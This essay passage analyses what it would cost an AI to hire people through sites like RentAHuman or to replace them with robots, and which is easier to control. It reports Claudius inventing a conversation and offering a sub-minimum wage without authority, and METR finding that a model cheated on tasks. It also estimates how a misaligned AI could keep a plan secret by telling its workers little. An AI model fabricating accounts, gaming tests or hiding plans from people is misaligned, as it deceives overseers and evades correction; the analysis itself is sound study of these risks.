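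Neither incident shows whether an AI would choose a person or another AI if it could freely use either. OpenAI's agents needed computer work and had one another available, while the agent in AISI's exercise needed, in effect, a signature from someone it didn't control. Whether an AI can rely on other agents or people to obey it is a separate question. To find out what agents prefer, researchers would have to offer them jobs that either a person or another agent could do, and vary the price and speed of each. They would also need to compare models with different training, since agents that have learned to work together may keep doing so even when a person would be more useful.

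## What it costs to find, instruct and check people

An agent that needs a person has to find one, explain the job, and check afterwards whether it was done. The wage is the obvious cost, but an agent that offers $25 for an errand can easily lose more than $25 if nobody turns up. The argument from ants is about these other problems, since wages are not what stops people from hiring ants.

The best place to see the work of finding, instructing and checking people is RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened in February 2026. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the requester describes the task and the proof it wants, chooses a person or lets an AI agent choose, reviews the proof, and then releases a payment that the platform has been holding. An agent can search profiles by location and hourly rate and write to somebody directly,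 or post a job and wait for applicants (Becher, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, 2026). The proof is typically a photograph marked with the time or place.

### Wages and applicants

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Excluding two joke listings that offered around a million dollars each, the median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Workers were asking for about $25 to $70 an hour, with many near $50, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. Most listings offered a fixed price for the whole job, so the median listing would buy about half an hour of work at $50 an hour.

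Many people still applied, with the median listing drawing 29 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in total, but their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. A single listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in all, so even the lower total comes to about two and a half applications per place. A human manager might spend an hour reading 29 applications, which would make a $25 job hardly worth advertising, but an AI can read them in seconds for a few cents.

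Getting applicants was much easier than getting work done. Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 listings (12.2%) as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any place, because requesters can close listings by hand. Of the 12,049 places for workers, 295 were filled, or about 2.4%. (Mehta and Deshkumar divide the 295 filled places by the 303 listings and report 97.4%, which can't be right, and their breakdown by channel implies 0.8%.) More than half of the listings were still open, and the site was less than three weeks old, so none of these figures gives the chance that somebody would do a sensible job at a fair price. They do suggest that an agent shouldn't assume a job will get done because many people have applied.

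The number of registered workers is even less informative. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count. But an agent that needs a door photographed in Leeds this afternoon can use only those who live nearby, are free, and still use the site. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that in the site's early days, when it claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

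In March, Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Becher also reports more than 590,000 workers for 11,300 active listings, or about 50 workers per listing. The true ratio may have been higher, because the site seems to count places as listings. In February its homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for jobs, which is exactly the number of places that Mehta and Deshkumar found. With so many workers competing for each job, an agent can be selective and pay little. If agents began hiring in large numbers, pay would probably rise.

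### How many of the employers were AI systems

Nobody knows how many of RentAHuman's jobs come from AI systems acting by themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 32.7% of the listings came through channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too, and an agent controlling a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor. Some accounts behaved like programs. One posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, faster than most people could think of a job and describe it. But a person could have told a program to post them.

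The site's labels don't help much in identifying which requesters are AI agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a snapshot from 31 May and kept 779 listings that asked a person to do something. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. The labels probably miss some agents, since in February the site had labelled 300 of its 303 listings "human", including every one that arrived through a software channel.

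YeckehZaare also searched two rival markets. One had a single listing and the other had none. When he checked again in August, the first had no open listings and the second had four. The small number of listings is better evidence that agents don't need a special site to hire people than that they don't hire them. An agent that wants a parcel moved can order an ordinary courier online, as its owner would, and that purchase wouldn't show up on any site built for AI.

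Some of the demand comes from companies that build machines. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists recording household chores for robot training among the jobs the company has handled. Some of the people it finds work for are therefore helping to make robots that could replace them.

### Instructions are cheap and checking often isn't

Writing instructions costs an AI almost nothing. It can produce a page of directions in seconds, translate it, and answer a worker's questions at any hour. Workers can also make up for some mistakes in the instructions. If the AI sends someone to an entrance that closed last year, for example, that person will usually find another way in.

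Checking whether a job was done as asked is the harder problem, though the effort it takes varies a great deal between jobs. When a technician replaces a disk, the storage software can detect and test the new one, so checking takes almost no effort. When someone holds up a sign on a street corner for three hours, a photograph proves only that they were there when it was taken.

Requesters on RentAHuman ask for a lot of proof. In YeckehZaare's snapshot, they wanted a photograph in 37.1% of listings, video in 26.6%, and something that identified the worker in 30.9%. In about a fifth, they required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. These figures somewhat overstate how much checking goes on, because sometimes the photograph was the job, and YeckehZaare's method doesn't separate those cases from photographs wanted as proof. He also recorded only what requesters asked for, so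 he can't tell whether workers supplied it or whether anyone looked at it.

Listings labelled as coming from agents or bots asked for photographs more often than other listings did (56.9% against 35.1%). YeckehZaare doesn't regard the difference as confirmed, because so few requesters posted the labelled listings. If it is real, one reason may be that an agent can't go and look for itself.

Asking for proof shifts some of the checking work to the worker, who has to take pictures, upload them, and perhaps show a stranger identification, all for $10. At present, agents don't seem to pay extra for this. Listings that asked for more proof attracted slightly fewer applications per place, but the link disappeared once YeckehZaare allowed for how long each listing had been public. If there were fewer workers to choose from, agents would probably have to pay for the inconvenience.

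An agent that doesn't trust the proof can pay someone else to check. To find out whether a shop is open, it can ask three people and compare their answers, which raises the price from $25 to $75, though all three might be guessing. It can send an inspector to check physical work, but the inspector also costs money and might also be lazy. Eventually the agent has to trust someone or find a job whose result it can check itself.

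### A reporter looks for work

The *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on RentAHuman soon after it opened. As Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Rogers asked for $20 an hour, then cut his rate to $5, and heard nothing at either rate. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply.

An agent did accept him almost at once for a second job, delivering flowers to Anthropic's offices for $110. The delivery turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up, and Rogers lost interest. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, sometimes half an hour apart, to ask whether the flowers had arrived, and then started emailing him at work. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* also describes his last attempt, putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, and his contact changed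 the meeting place during the ride. The flyers weren't ready when he arrived, and after two days he had earned nothing.

This is one person's experience of a new website, and Rogers was partly there for the story. But the agent offered an attractive price, had a willing applicant and sent prompt, clear messages, and it still didn't get its flowers delivered. Rogers had changed his mind, and the agent had nothing to offer him except more messages. A human employer might have realized after the second message that a third would not help.

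Workers face a similar risk. One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked, and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Futurism reports a dispute over a $270 job, for which a content creator spent two days releasing a lobster into the sea and filming it. He said he hadn't been paid, while the people behind the bot that hired him said they had sent the money. If agents often fail to pay, workers will probably ask for payment in advance.

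### The AI shopkeeper and its regular helpers

Much of the trouble on RentAHuman comes from dealing with a stranger each time. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people because finding a supplier and agreeing terms for every task has a cost. An AI has the same reason to keep using the same people.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. They told Claude that Andon Labs staff could restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee and would answer its questions for free, so it didn't have to look for workers. Checking their work was also easy, because the customers worked in the building and could tell Claude when something was wrong.

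The shop lost money because of Claudius's mistakes, not because of the physical labour. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to anyone who pressed it, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also had trouble keeping track of its helpers. It invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, and when a real employee pointed out that there was no Sarah, it threatened to look for another restocking service, even though its workers had been reliable.

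The shop did much better later in 2025. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) partly credits newer models and better software, and says one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued Claudius from awkward situations with customers. Claudius also had to check with a person before buying anything. The human help therefore included some supervision, which the hourly fee for restocking doesn't include.

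According to Fortune (2026), an AI agent named Luna, run by Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers for a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. At a café, another of the company's agents advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. So agents can already do most of the work of recruitment. At the shop, though, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, which probably makes people much more willing to take the jobs.

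Regular workers can be unreliable too. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs asked its AI agent, Luna, to review the case. Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance from the company. A computer can easily count late arrivals, but deciding what to do about them is harder and, at least in this case, took some help from people.

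### What one parcel costs

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes an early request on RentAHuman for someone to collect a registered package from a post office. Landes mentions a $40 post office pickup that drew 30 applicants and remained undone. Landes doesn't say why, but a clerk might well refuse to give a registered package to a stranger without written permission, in which case more applicants wouldn't have helped.

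The $40 is a real posted price, and the other numbers here are assumptions. Say that each attempt costs the agent $1 in computing to post the job, choose someone and instruct them, and another 50 cents to check the result. Checking is cheap because a technician will scan the parcel when it arrives. Each failed attempt also loses a day, and a day without the spare disk costs the company $20. The agent pays the worker only if the parcel arrives, and it keeps trying until one does. If *p* is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the expected cost is:

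$40 + $1.50/*p* + $20 × (1/*p* − 1)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Wage | Search, instruction and checking | Delay | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $1.67 | $2.22 | about $44 |
| 50% | $40 | $3.00 | $20.00 | $63 |
| 20% | $40 | $7.50 | $80.00 | about $128 |

The full cost is barely more than the wage with a dependable worker, but about three times as much with undependable workers, and nearly all of the difference comes from waiting. The agent's effort adds very little to the cost in any of the three cases. A human manager who spent an hour on each attempt, at $40 an hour, would add $40 if the first attempt succeeded and $200 if it took five. So AI makes it practical to hire people for jobs too small to be worth a human manager's time.

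Changing the assumptions can change the answer a lot. If the agent couldn't check the work and had to pay for every attempt, at a 50% success rate it would spend $80 on wages for each parcel that arrived. If the parcel held $5,000 of equipment and one worker in fifty would steal it, the agent would lose an average of $100 per attempt to theft, which is more than the wage. It would have good reason to ask for identification, or to pay extra for a courier company that insures what it carries. A misaligned AI would also have to allow for the risk that a worker would expose or sabotage its plans, which could harm it far more than losing a parcel would.

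### Persuasion in place of pay

An AI might not have to pay the $40. People do a lot of unpaid work because someone asked nicely or because they believe in the cause, and an AI that was good at asking could use this. It could also persuade workers to accept less money or more checking.

There is some evidence that AI systems are already good at persuading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more relevant result, because people gave something up rather than just reporting a change of opinion. But giving money takes a moment, while collecting a parcel takes an afternoon. That gives a helper time to reconsider, even after agreeing to the task, as Rogers had agreed to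 deliver the flowers.

Asking people for help is also so cheap that an AI could afford to fail nearly every time. If a message cost two cents and one person in 500 agreed to help (both numbers are invented), each helper would cost $10. But some of the other 499 would report the messages as spam, and a misaligned AI would have to worry about what else they might report. An AI with something to hide would therefore do better to approach a few people who were likely to agree, which requires a more careful search.

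Workers can also persuade an AI. Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, and even in the second phase, the AI agent that supervised it approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. An AI that gives in so easily would probably overpay its workers too. But Claudius once offered too little. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

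Persuading someone to do the parcel job for free would save the agent at most the $40 wage. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the agent would still face $87.50 in overheads and delay, and volunteers might turn up even less often than people who expect to be paid. It would do better to ask one of the data centre's own technicians to stop at the post office on the way to work. The technician is already paid, has a reason to want the disk, and has an employer who can sign the form.

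## What it costs to replace a worker with a robot

An employer pays most of a robot's cost before it does any work, but can pay a person by the hour. So whether a robot is cheaper depends on how soon the savings on wages cover its price. In an optimistic example from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks.

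The robot costs as much as 1,000 hours of the worker's time. If it were as productive as the worker, cost nothing to run, and had useful work to do around the clock, it would pay for itself in just under 42 days. But it would then be working 168 hours a week, which would replace about four people on 40-hour weeks. If there were only enough work for one of them, the robot would take 25 weeks to pay for itself.

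Binder describes a future in which AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, so these assumptions are more reasonable for his scenario than for a robot on sale in 2026.

### When a robot pays for itself

Let *P* be the robot's price, *h* the hours it works each day, *q* its hourly output as a fraction of a person's, *w* the person's hourly cost, and *m* the daily cost of running the robot, including electricity, repairs and any human help. Then:

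payback days = *P* / (*h* × *q* × *w* − *m*)

Suppose the $30,000 robot works 16 hours a day, produces 30% as much per hour as a person, and costs $50 a day to run. It replaces $144 of labour a day, which leaves $94 after running costs, so it pays for itself in about 319 days. The table shows what happens if only one number changes.

| Change to the example | Labour replaced per day | Left after running costs | Payback |
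|---|---|---|---|
| None | $144 | $94 | 319 days |
| Price halves to $15,000 | $144 | $94 | 160 days |
| Output doubles to 60% | $288 | $238 | 126 days |
| Running cost rises to $120 | $144 | $24 | 1,250 days |
| Output falls to 10% | $48 | −$2 | never |

The robot never pays for itself if the labour it replaces is worth no more than its running cost. In this example, that happens when the robot's output is below about 10% of a person's, or when people will do the job for less than about $10 an hour. A lower purchase price wouldn't help, because even a free robot would lose money. A robot also loses money if it wears out before it has paid for itself.

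The cost of a human worker, when compared with a robot's, should include more than the wage. An unreliable worker can cost an AI three times the wage once delays are included, so a robot would pay for itself sooner. Regular employees avoid much of this extra cost, which makes a robot harder to justify as a replacement for them than for strangers hired through a gig platform.

A robot saves labour costs only during the hours when it has work to do. At ten minutes each, replacing the twelve disks that fail at Backblaze each day would take a technician about two hours. Even if all twelve were in one building, a robot that replaced them all would save $60 of labour a day. With running costs of $50 a day, it would need more than eight years to earn back its $30,000 cost.

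### What humanoid robots cost

The Chinese company Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoid robots, sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Its cheapest model starts at just under $4,000, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Other robots cost much more. Leju, another Chinese maker, charged an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) for its Kuavo robots in 2025, and the American company Figure's robot costs $130,000, according to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). Binder's $30,000 is within the range of current prices, but a robot at that price may not be able to do the job.

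Unitree's average price per humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, from about 593,000 yuan to 167,000. Over roughly the same period, its average production cost fell by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, so most of the drop in price came from a smaller markup. The price could still fall by more than half before it reached the cost of production, but after that Unitree would have to make the robots more cheaply.

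The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that machines will get cheaper the way computer chips did. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says machines that move real loads are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. In the example above, this would cut the payback period from 319 days to 80.

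Research firms disagree on how many humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. One estimated 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A second counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and a third nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). All three research firms found that shipments had at least tripled in a year.

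It's also unclear how many of these robots do paid work. The first firm classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, but the second expects industrial and service uses to overtake entertainment, research and data collection over the next five years, which suggests they haven't yet.

### How much work a robot does

Makers tend to publicise the jobs their robots do well, so independent tests are more useful for estimating output. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available AI models on one robot arm with a two-finger gripper. The arm had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the person running each trial didn't know which model was in control. Even the best models took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm remotely.

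According to the launch post for PhAIL, people moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 when they operated the arm remotely. The best model moved 64, or about 5% of the rate by hand. It completed just under half of the work within the time limit and needed help every four minutes. In the example, a robot with that output would replace $23 of labour a day, which would not cover its $50 running cost.

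Arkhangelskiy trained the models on only about 13 hours of demonstrations, using each developer's standard method without adjusting it. A company preparing a robot for one job would probably get better results, and newer models may too. But small changes in the setup also caused large drops in performance. One model's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when the camera and the first bin were on opposite sides of the workspace. A robot that works well in a demonstration may therefore do much worse in a different building.

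Rivière and Denain reviewed many tasks and found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. One of the better results comes from a commercial laundry, where a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels in three months and 99% passed a quality check. In an earlier test, it folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, which Rivière and Denain describe as roughly 60% of human speed. That figure seems too high unless the folds were elaborate, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, and 60% would mean a person needs a full minute.

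Companies testing humanoids in factories report lower output than DYNA does. UBTech says its Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity and hopes to reach 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A person still has to change the robot's hands between some tasks. On narrower jobs, a robot can be faster than a person. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that cuts screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. At that speed, it would produce about 140% of the worker's output on that operation.

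Xinhua also reports that Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Aitu's chief executive told the Chinese outlet 潮新闻, in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), that the prototype worked at 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency. Both claims can be true only if the robot is cheap. If a garment worker costs $5 an hour (an assumed figure), a robot with 30% of the worker's output, running 20 hours a day, replaces $30 of labour a day. Over 18 months that is about $16,400, which would have to cover the robot's price and running costs.

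### Batteries, repairs and human help

A battery-powered robot has to stop to recharge or change batteries. Rivière and Denain put battery life at about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones. Unitree lists about two hours for its G1 humanoid. If a robot spent as long charging as working, it could work at most 12 hours a day, and the payback period in the example would rise from 319 days to 517. Using spare batteries would recover most of the lost time, and UBTech's demonstration robots can already change their own batteries.

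Breakdowns could be more expensive, but there is little public data on how long a humanoid's joints and hands last in a factory. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. If each repair cost $1,500, one a month would use up the whole $50 a day that the example allows for running costs. One a week would cost $214 a day, more than the $144 of labour that the robot replaces.

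A robot can also be out of service without breaking down. The reporter for 潮新闻 repeatedly asked manufacturers to see their humanoids at work, and they always declined, most often because the robots were back in the laboratory for adjustment. Days spent there should be subtracted from the robot's working hours.

Human help may be the largest running cost. Supervising robots for 16 hours a day, at $30 an hour, costs $480. The robot in the example earns $94 a day before supervision costs, so each supervisor must look after at least six robots to avoid a loss. With six robots per supervisor, each robot takes nearly six years to pay for itself. With twenty, it takes about 14 months. If each robot needed a minute of help after every four minutes of work, a supervisor could handle only five, and the robots would lose money.

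Some companies have people operate their robots remotely when the software fails. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Remote operation can make sense when it is dangerous or expensive for a person to be on site. Otherwise the employer still has to pay someone, who may well get less done than they would by hand. In the PhAIL tests, the remote operator moved a quarter as many items as a person working by hand.

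An AI agent might be able to do the remote operator's work itself. If a robot misunderstood where to put a box, a more capable AI could look through the robot's camera and correct the mistake. But if the robot fell over or dropped the box out of reach, better instructions might not help, and someone would have to walk over and fix the problem.

### Whether robots need a better sense of touch

Brooks thinks robots will struggle to match human hands for a long time because they lack a comparable sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long. The skin on the palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors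 for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and the muscles also sense force.

Supporters of humanoid robots hope that AI will learn to use hands from large amounts of data, as it learned to recognise speech and produce text. Brooks replies that engineers already knew how to record sound, pictures and writing, and how to keep the parts of the signal that people need. They have no comparable way to record touch and play it back. Figure and Tesla have trained their robots largely on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not what they feel. If skilled work depends on what the hands feel, more videos won't supply that information.

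Brooks also says that nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength and durability that industry needs, so factories mostly use two-finger grippers and suction cups. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and he says investors ask why it bothers when humanoids are coming. But he has also spent decades building robots, including humanoids that his earlier company sold to factories.

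Other sensors might make up for a robot hand's lack of touch. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, compares robot hands with self-driving cars, which have cameras that can't do everything a human eye can but also use radar and lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Cotra suspects that robots' control software limits them more than their bodies do. Binder notes that people who have lost a hand have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A capable enough AI might do as well with tools as simple.

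The match experiment gives some support to both sides. The woman still lit the match after losing the feeling in her fingertips, though much more slowly. In the example, a robot with a quarter of a person's output would pay for itself in about 14 months. But the woman still had a human brain and feeling in the rest of her hand, and a robot would have neither.

The PhAIL results help to separate the effects of hands and software. People moved four times as many items by hand as they did with the robot arm, and about five times as many with the arm as the best AI model did. If better software allowed the AI to match the remote operator, its output would rise from 5% to 25% of that of a person working by hand. A robot that lost money every day would then pay for itself, with no improvement to its gripper. (The operator also had to work at a distance, so the gripper may not explain all of the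 first gap.)

But moving spoons between bins is much easier than working by feel. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence has turned a key in a lock without sensing force, but the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across a set of similarly difficult tasks. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug in connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. If independent tests confirmed this, it would be good evidence against Brooks. Amazon advertises its warehouse arm, Vulcan, as its first robot with a sense of touch, which suggests that touch is useful even when much cruder than a person's. Brooks is probably right that video alone won't teach robots the most delicate jobs, but many jobs require far less dexterity than a human hand has.

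### Why a simple machine and a person often cost less

A factory can automate most of a job without a robot that does everything the worker did. Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot can do 90% of the work, with a person to bring it a box of parts. The simpler robot can plug into the wall, and it can't fall over if it doesn't walk. It is also cheaper, lasts longer and is easier to repair.

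Suppose a fixed arm costs $50,000 to buy and install, does 90% of a job at human speed, and costs $50 a day to run. In a 16-hour day it replaces $432 of labour, so it pays for itself in about 131 days. The humanoid in the earlier example costs $20,000 less but takes 319 days to pay for itself. These numbers are invented, and the saving depends on the person who does the other 10% of the job having other work for the rest of their time. In a large factory, that person could look after several arms, but in a small workshop they might spend most of the day waiting.

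Vulcan works much like this. It picks and stores items at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Simpler machines aren't always cheap. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000, but they also find that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for an industrial job. Factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), many times the number of humanoids that makers shipped in the first half of 2026.

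Humanoids are more attractive when the work changes often. A workshop with twenty jobs can't afford twenty fixed machines, while a humanoid could in principle move from one job to the next. But robots still adapt poorly to new objects and places, so a person will usually be the better choice for this kind of work too.

Employers can also change the job to suit a simple machine. Data centres have done this since the 1980s with tape libraries, cabinets that hold thousands of magnetic tape cartridges. A gripper on rails takes a cartridge from its slot and puts it into a drive. It doesn't need a human-like hand because the cartridges are all the same shape and the slots never move. A technician repairs the gripper when it jams.

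## Which is easier to control, people or machines?

A contractor who agrees to install some servers may do it carelessly, or leave halfway through for a better-paid job. The client might find out only when the servers fail. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done and the agent does it, but their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent does. When an AI hires a contractor, the AI is the principal and the contractor is the agent, but calling the contractor a worker avoids confusion with AI agents.

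In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define the cost of this problem as the sum of three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes watching the worker and setting budgets and operating rules. The worker may spend money on what they call bonding, such as a deposit to cover any damage. The worker will still sometimes make decisions that the principal wouldn't have made, and the harm from these is the residual loss. On the server job, an AI might spend $30 on tests and photographs, the contractor might pay $20 for insurance, and slow work might still cost the AI $50. These invented figures add up to $100, on top of the price of the work itself.

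Jensen and Meckling were mainly interested in company managers who spend shareholders' money, but they thought the same problem existed in every cooperative effort. Although they had people in mind, their reasoning applies to any worker whose aims might differ from the principal's, and that worker could be another AI system.

### Make or buy

A company that needs a part can make it or buy it, and an AI that needs work done has a similar choice. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) points out that an employment contract is unusual because it leaves most of the work unspecified. The employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later. This suits an employer that can't predict what it will need. An AI running a data centre doesn't know which machine will fail next March, so it would do better to employ a technician than to negotiate each repair.

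Coase also asks why one giant company doesn't do everything. His main answer is that organising each additional activity eventually costs more than buying it, and that managers make more mistakes as the work becomes more varied and spread out. An AI that could run many copies of itself might have much less trouble keeping track of such work, so it might do a lot in-house that a company run by people would buy.

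Whether an AI should use an outside supplier for a particular job depends partly on how easily it could switch to another. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, argues that buying works well when the equipment and skills involved are useful to many customers. If one courier is unreliable, the AI can call another. But if a supplier has built a cooling system that fits only one data centre, neither side can easily replace the other, and no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. When something expensive does go wrong, each side can hold out for better terms. It's then often better for one owner to control both the data centre and the cooling system. The same applies to skills learned on the job, since a technician who has spent five years with an unusual system is hard to replace. Williamson developed this theory himself, but he cites reviews of more than 800 tests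 by other researchers, most of which supported it.

Ownership also has drawbacks. Williamson thinks a company that buys its supplier can't just leave it alone and step in only when that would help, because neither side can trust the other to stick to the arrangement. The new owner controls the accounts and can move the supplier's profits to itself, and the supplier's managers have less reason to look after equipment they no longer own.

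None of this shows that an AI would build machines. A company that wants more control over its cooling system can hire an engineer, and so could an AI, directly or through a company. To conclude that the AI would build a robot, we also have to assume that robots are easier to control than employees.

### What a disloyal worker could cost

Employees can quit without notice, go on strike, report their employer to the police or damage the equipment. One reader who replied to Grace's essay on ants argued that this could make people useless to an AI. The reader thought it was probably a mistake to hire someone with even a 1% chance of actively trying to harm you, because if 1% of the people an AI hired smashed its robots, the damage might outweigh the value of the other 99%.

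The argument works if a worker can do a lot of damage. A worker with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss costs the AI $10,000 on average, or 400 times the price of a $25 errand. But a worker hired to photograph a shop front can't easily do anything worse than send a false picture. The AI might then lose the $25, so a 1% chance of betrayal costs it 25 cents on average. The chance is probably below 1%, since few people have a reason to sabotage the photograph.

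An AI can make people safer to hire by limiting the damage they can do. It can give a cleaner a key to only one room, or let a technician replace disks that hold only encrypted data. Banks employ thousands of people who could gain by stealing, and they manage that risk by limiting how much each one can take. The AI can also pay people on time and treat them decently, which gives them less reason to turn against it.

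Secrecy is harder to protect in this way, because even someone with a small part in a plan can expose it. Suppose 100 people each know enough to expose an AI's plan, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table compares this with the result for a much lower chance of exposure.

| People who know enough | Nobody exposes the plan, at 1% each | Nobody exposes it, at 0.0245% each |
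|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 78% |

The lower rate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimates how often people give away secrets. It uses three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The estimates range from about 4 to about 245 leaks per million people a year, and the table uses the higher figure. By that measure, a 1% yearly chance per person is about 40 times too high.

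But Grimes meant these as lower bounds. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and this makes each person look better at keeping secrets than they were. He also used only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimate the other way. Many of those involved were government employees who could have lost their careers or gone to prison for talking. Strangers hired online by an AI would have less to lose, and some would enjoy telling the story. For an obviously criminal plan, 1% might be too low.

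An AI could tell people very little, which would remove much of the risk that they expose its plan. A courier who hasn't been told what a box of ordinary electronics is for can't reveal its purpose. The plan could then involve thousands of people while only a few knew enough to expose it, though investigators might still work out the plan's purpose by comparing what different workers had seen.

The 37% also depends on the workers acting independently, which they often don't. If one of them becomes suspicious and talks to the others, several may come forward together, or nobody may. If workers tend to act alike but each still has a 1% chance of talking, the secret is more likely to be kept than the table shows. If all 100 always did the same thing, it would be kept 99% of the time. But acting together is a much bigger problem for work that has to continue every day. A factory can keep running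 with one worker in a hundred absent, but a strike by all of them would close it.

### Whether machines do as they are told

For a fixed job that a simple machine can do, the machine is easier to control than a person. A worker who fetches tapes in a tape library could join a union or call a journalist. A mechanical gripper doing the same job can jam, but the owner can work out roughly how often and keep a spare.

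It's less clear that this is true of AI agents, which choose their own way of doing a job. The best evidence comes from tests of how well they follow rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task had ruled out.

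| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

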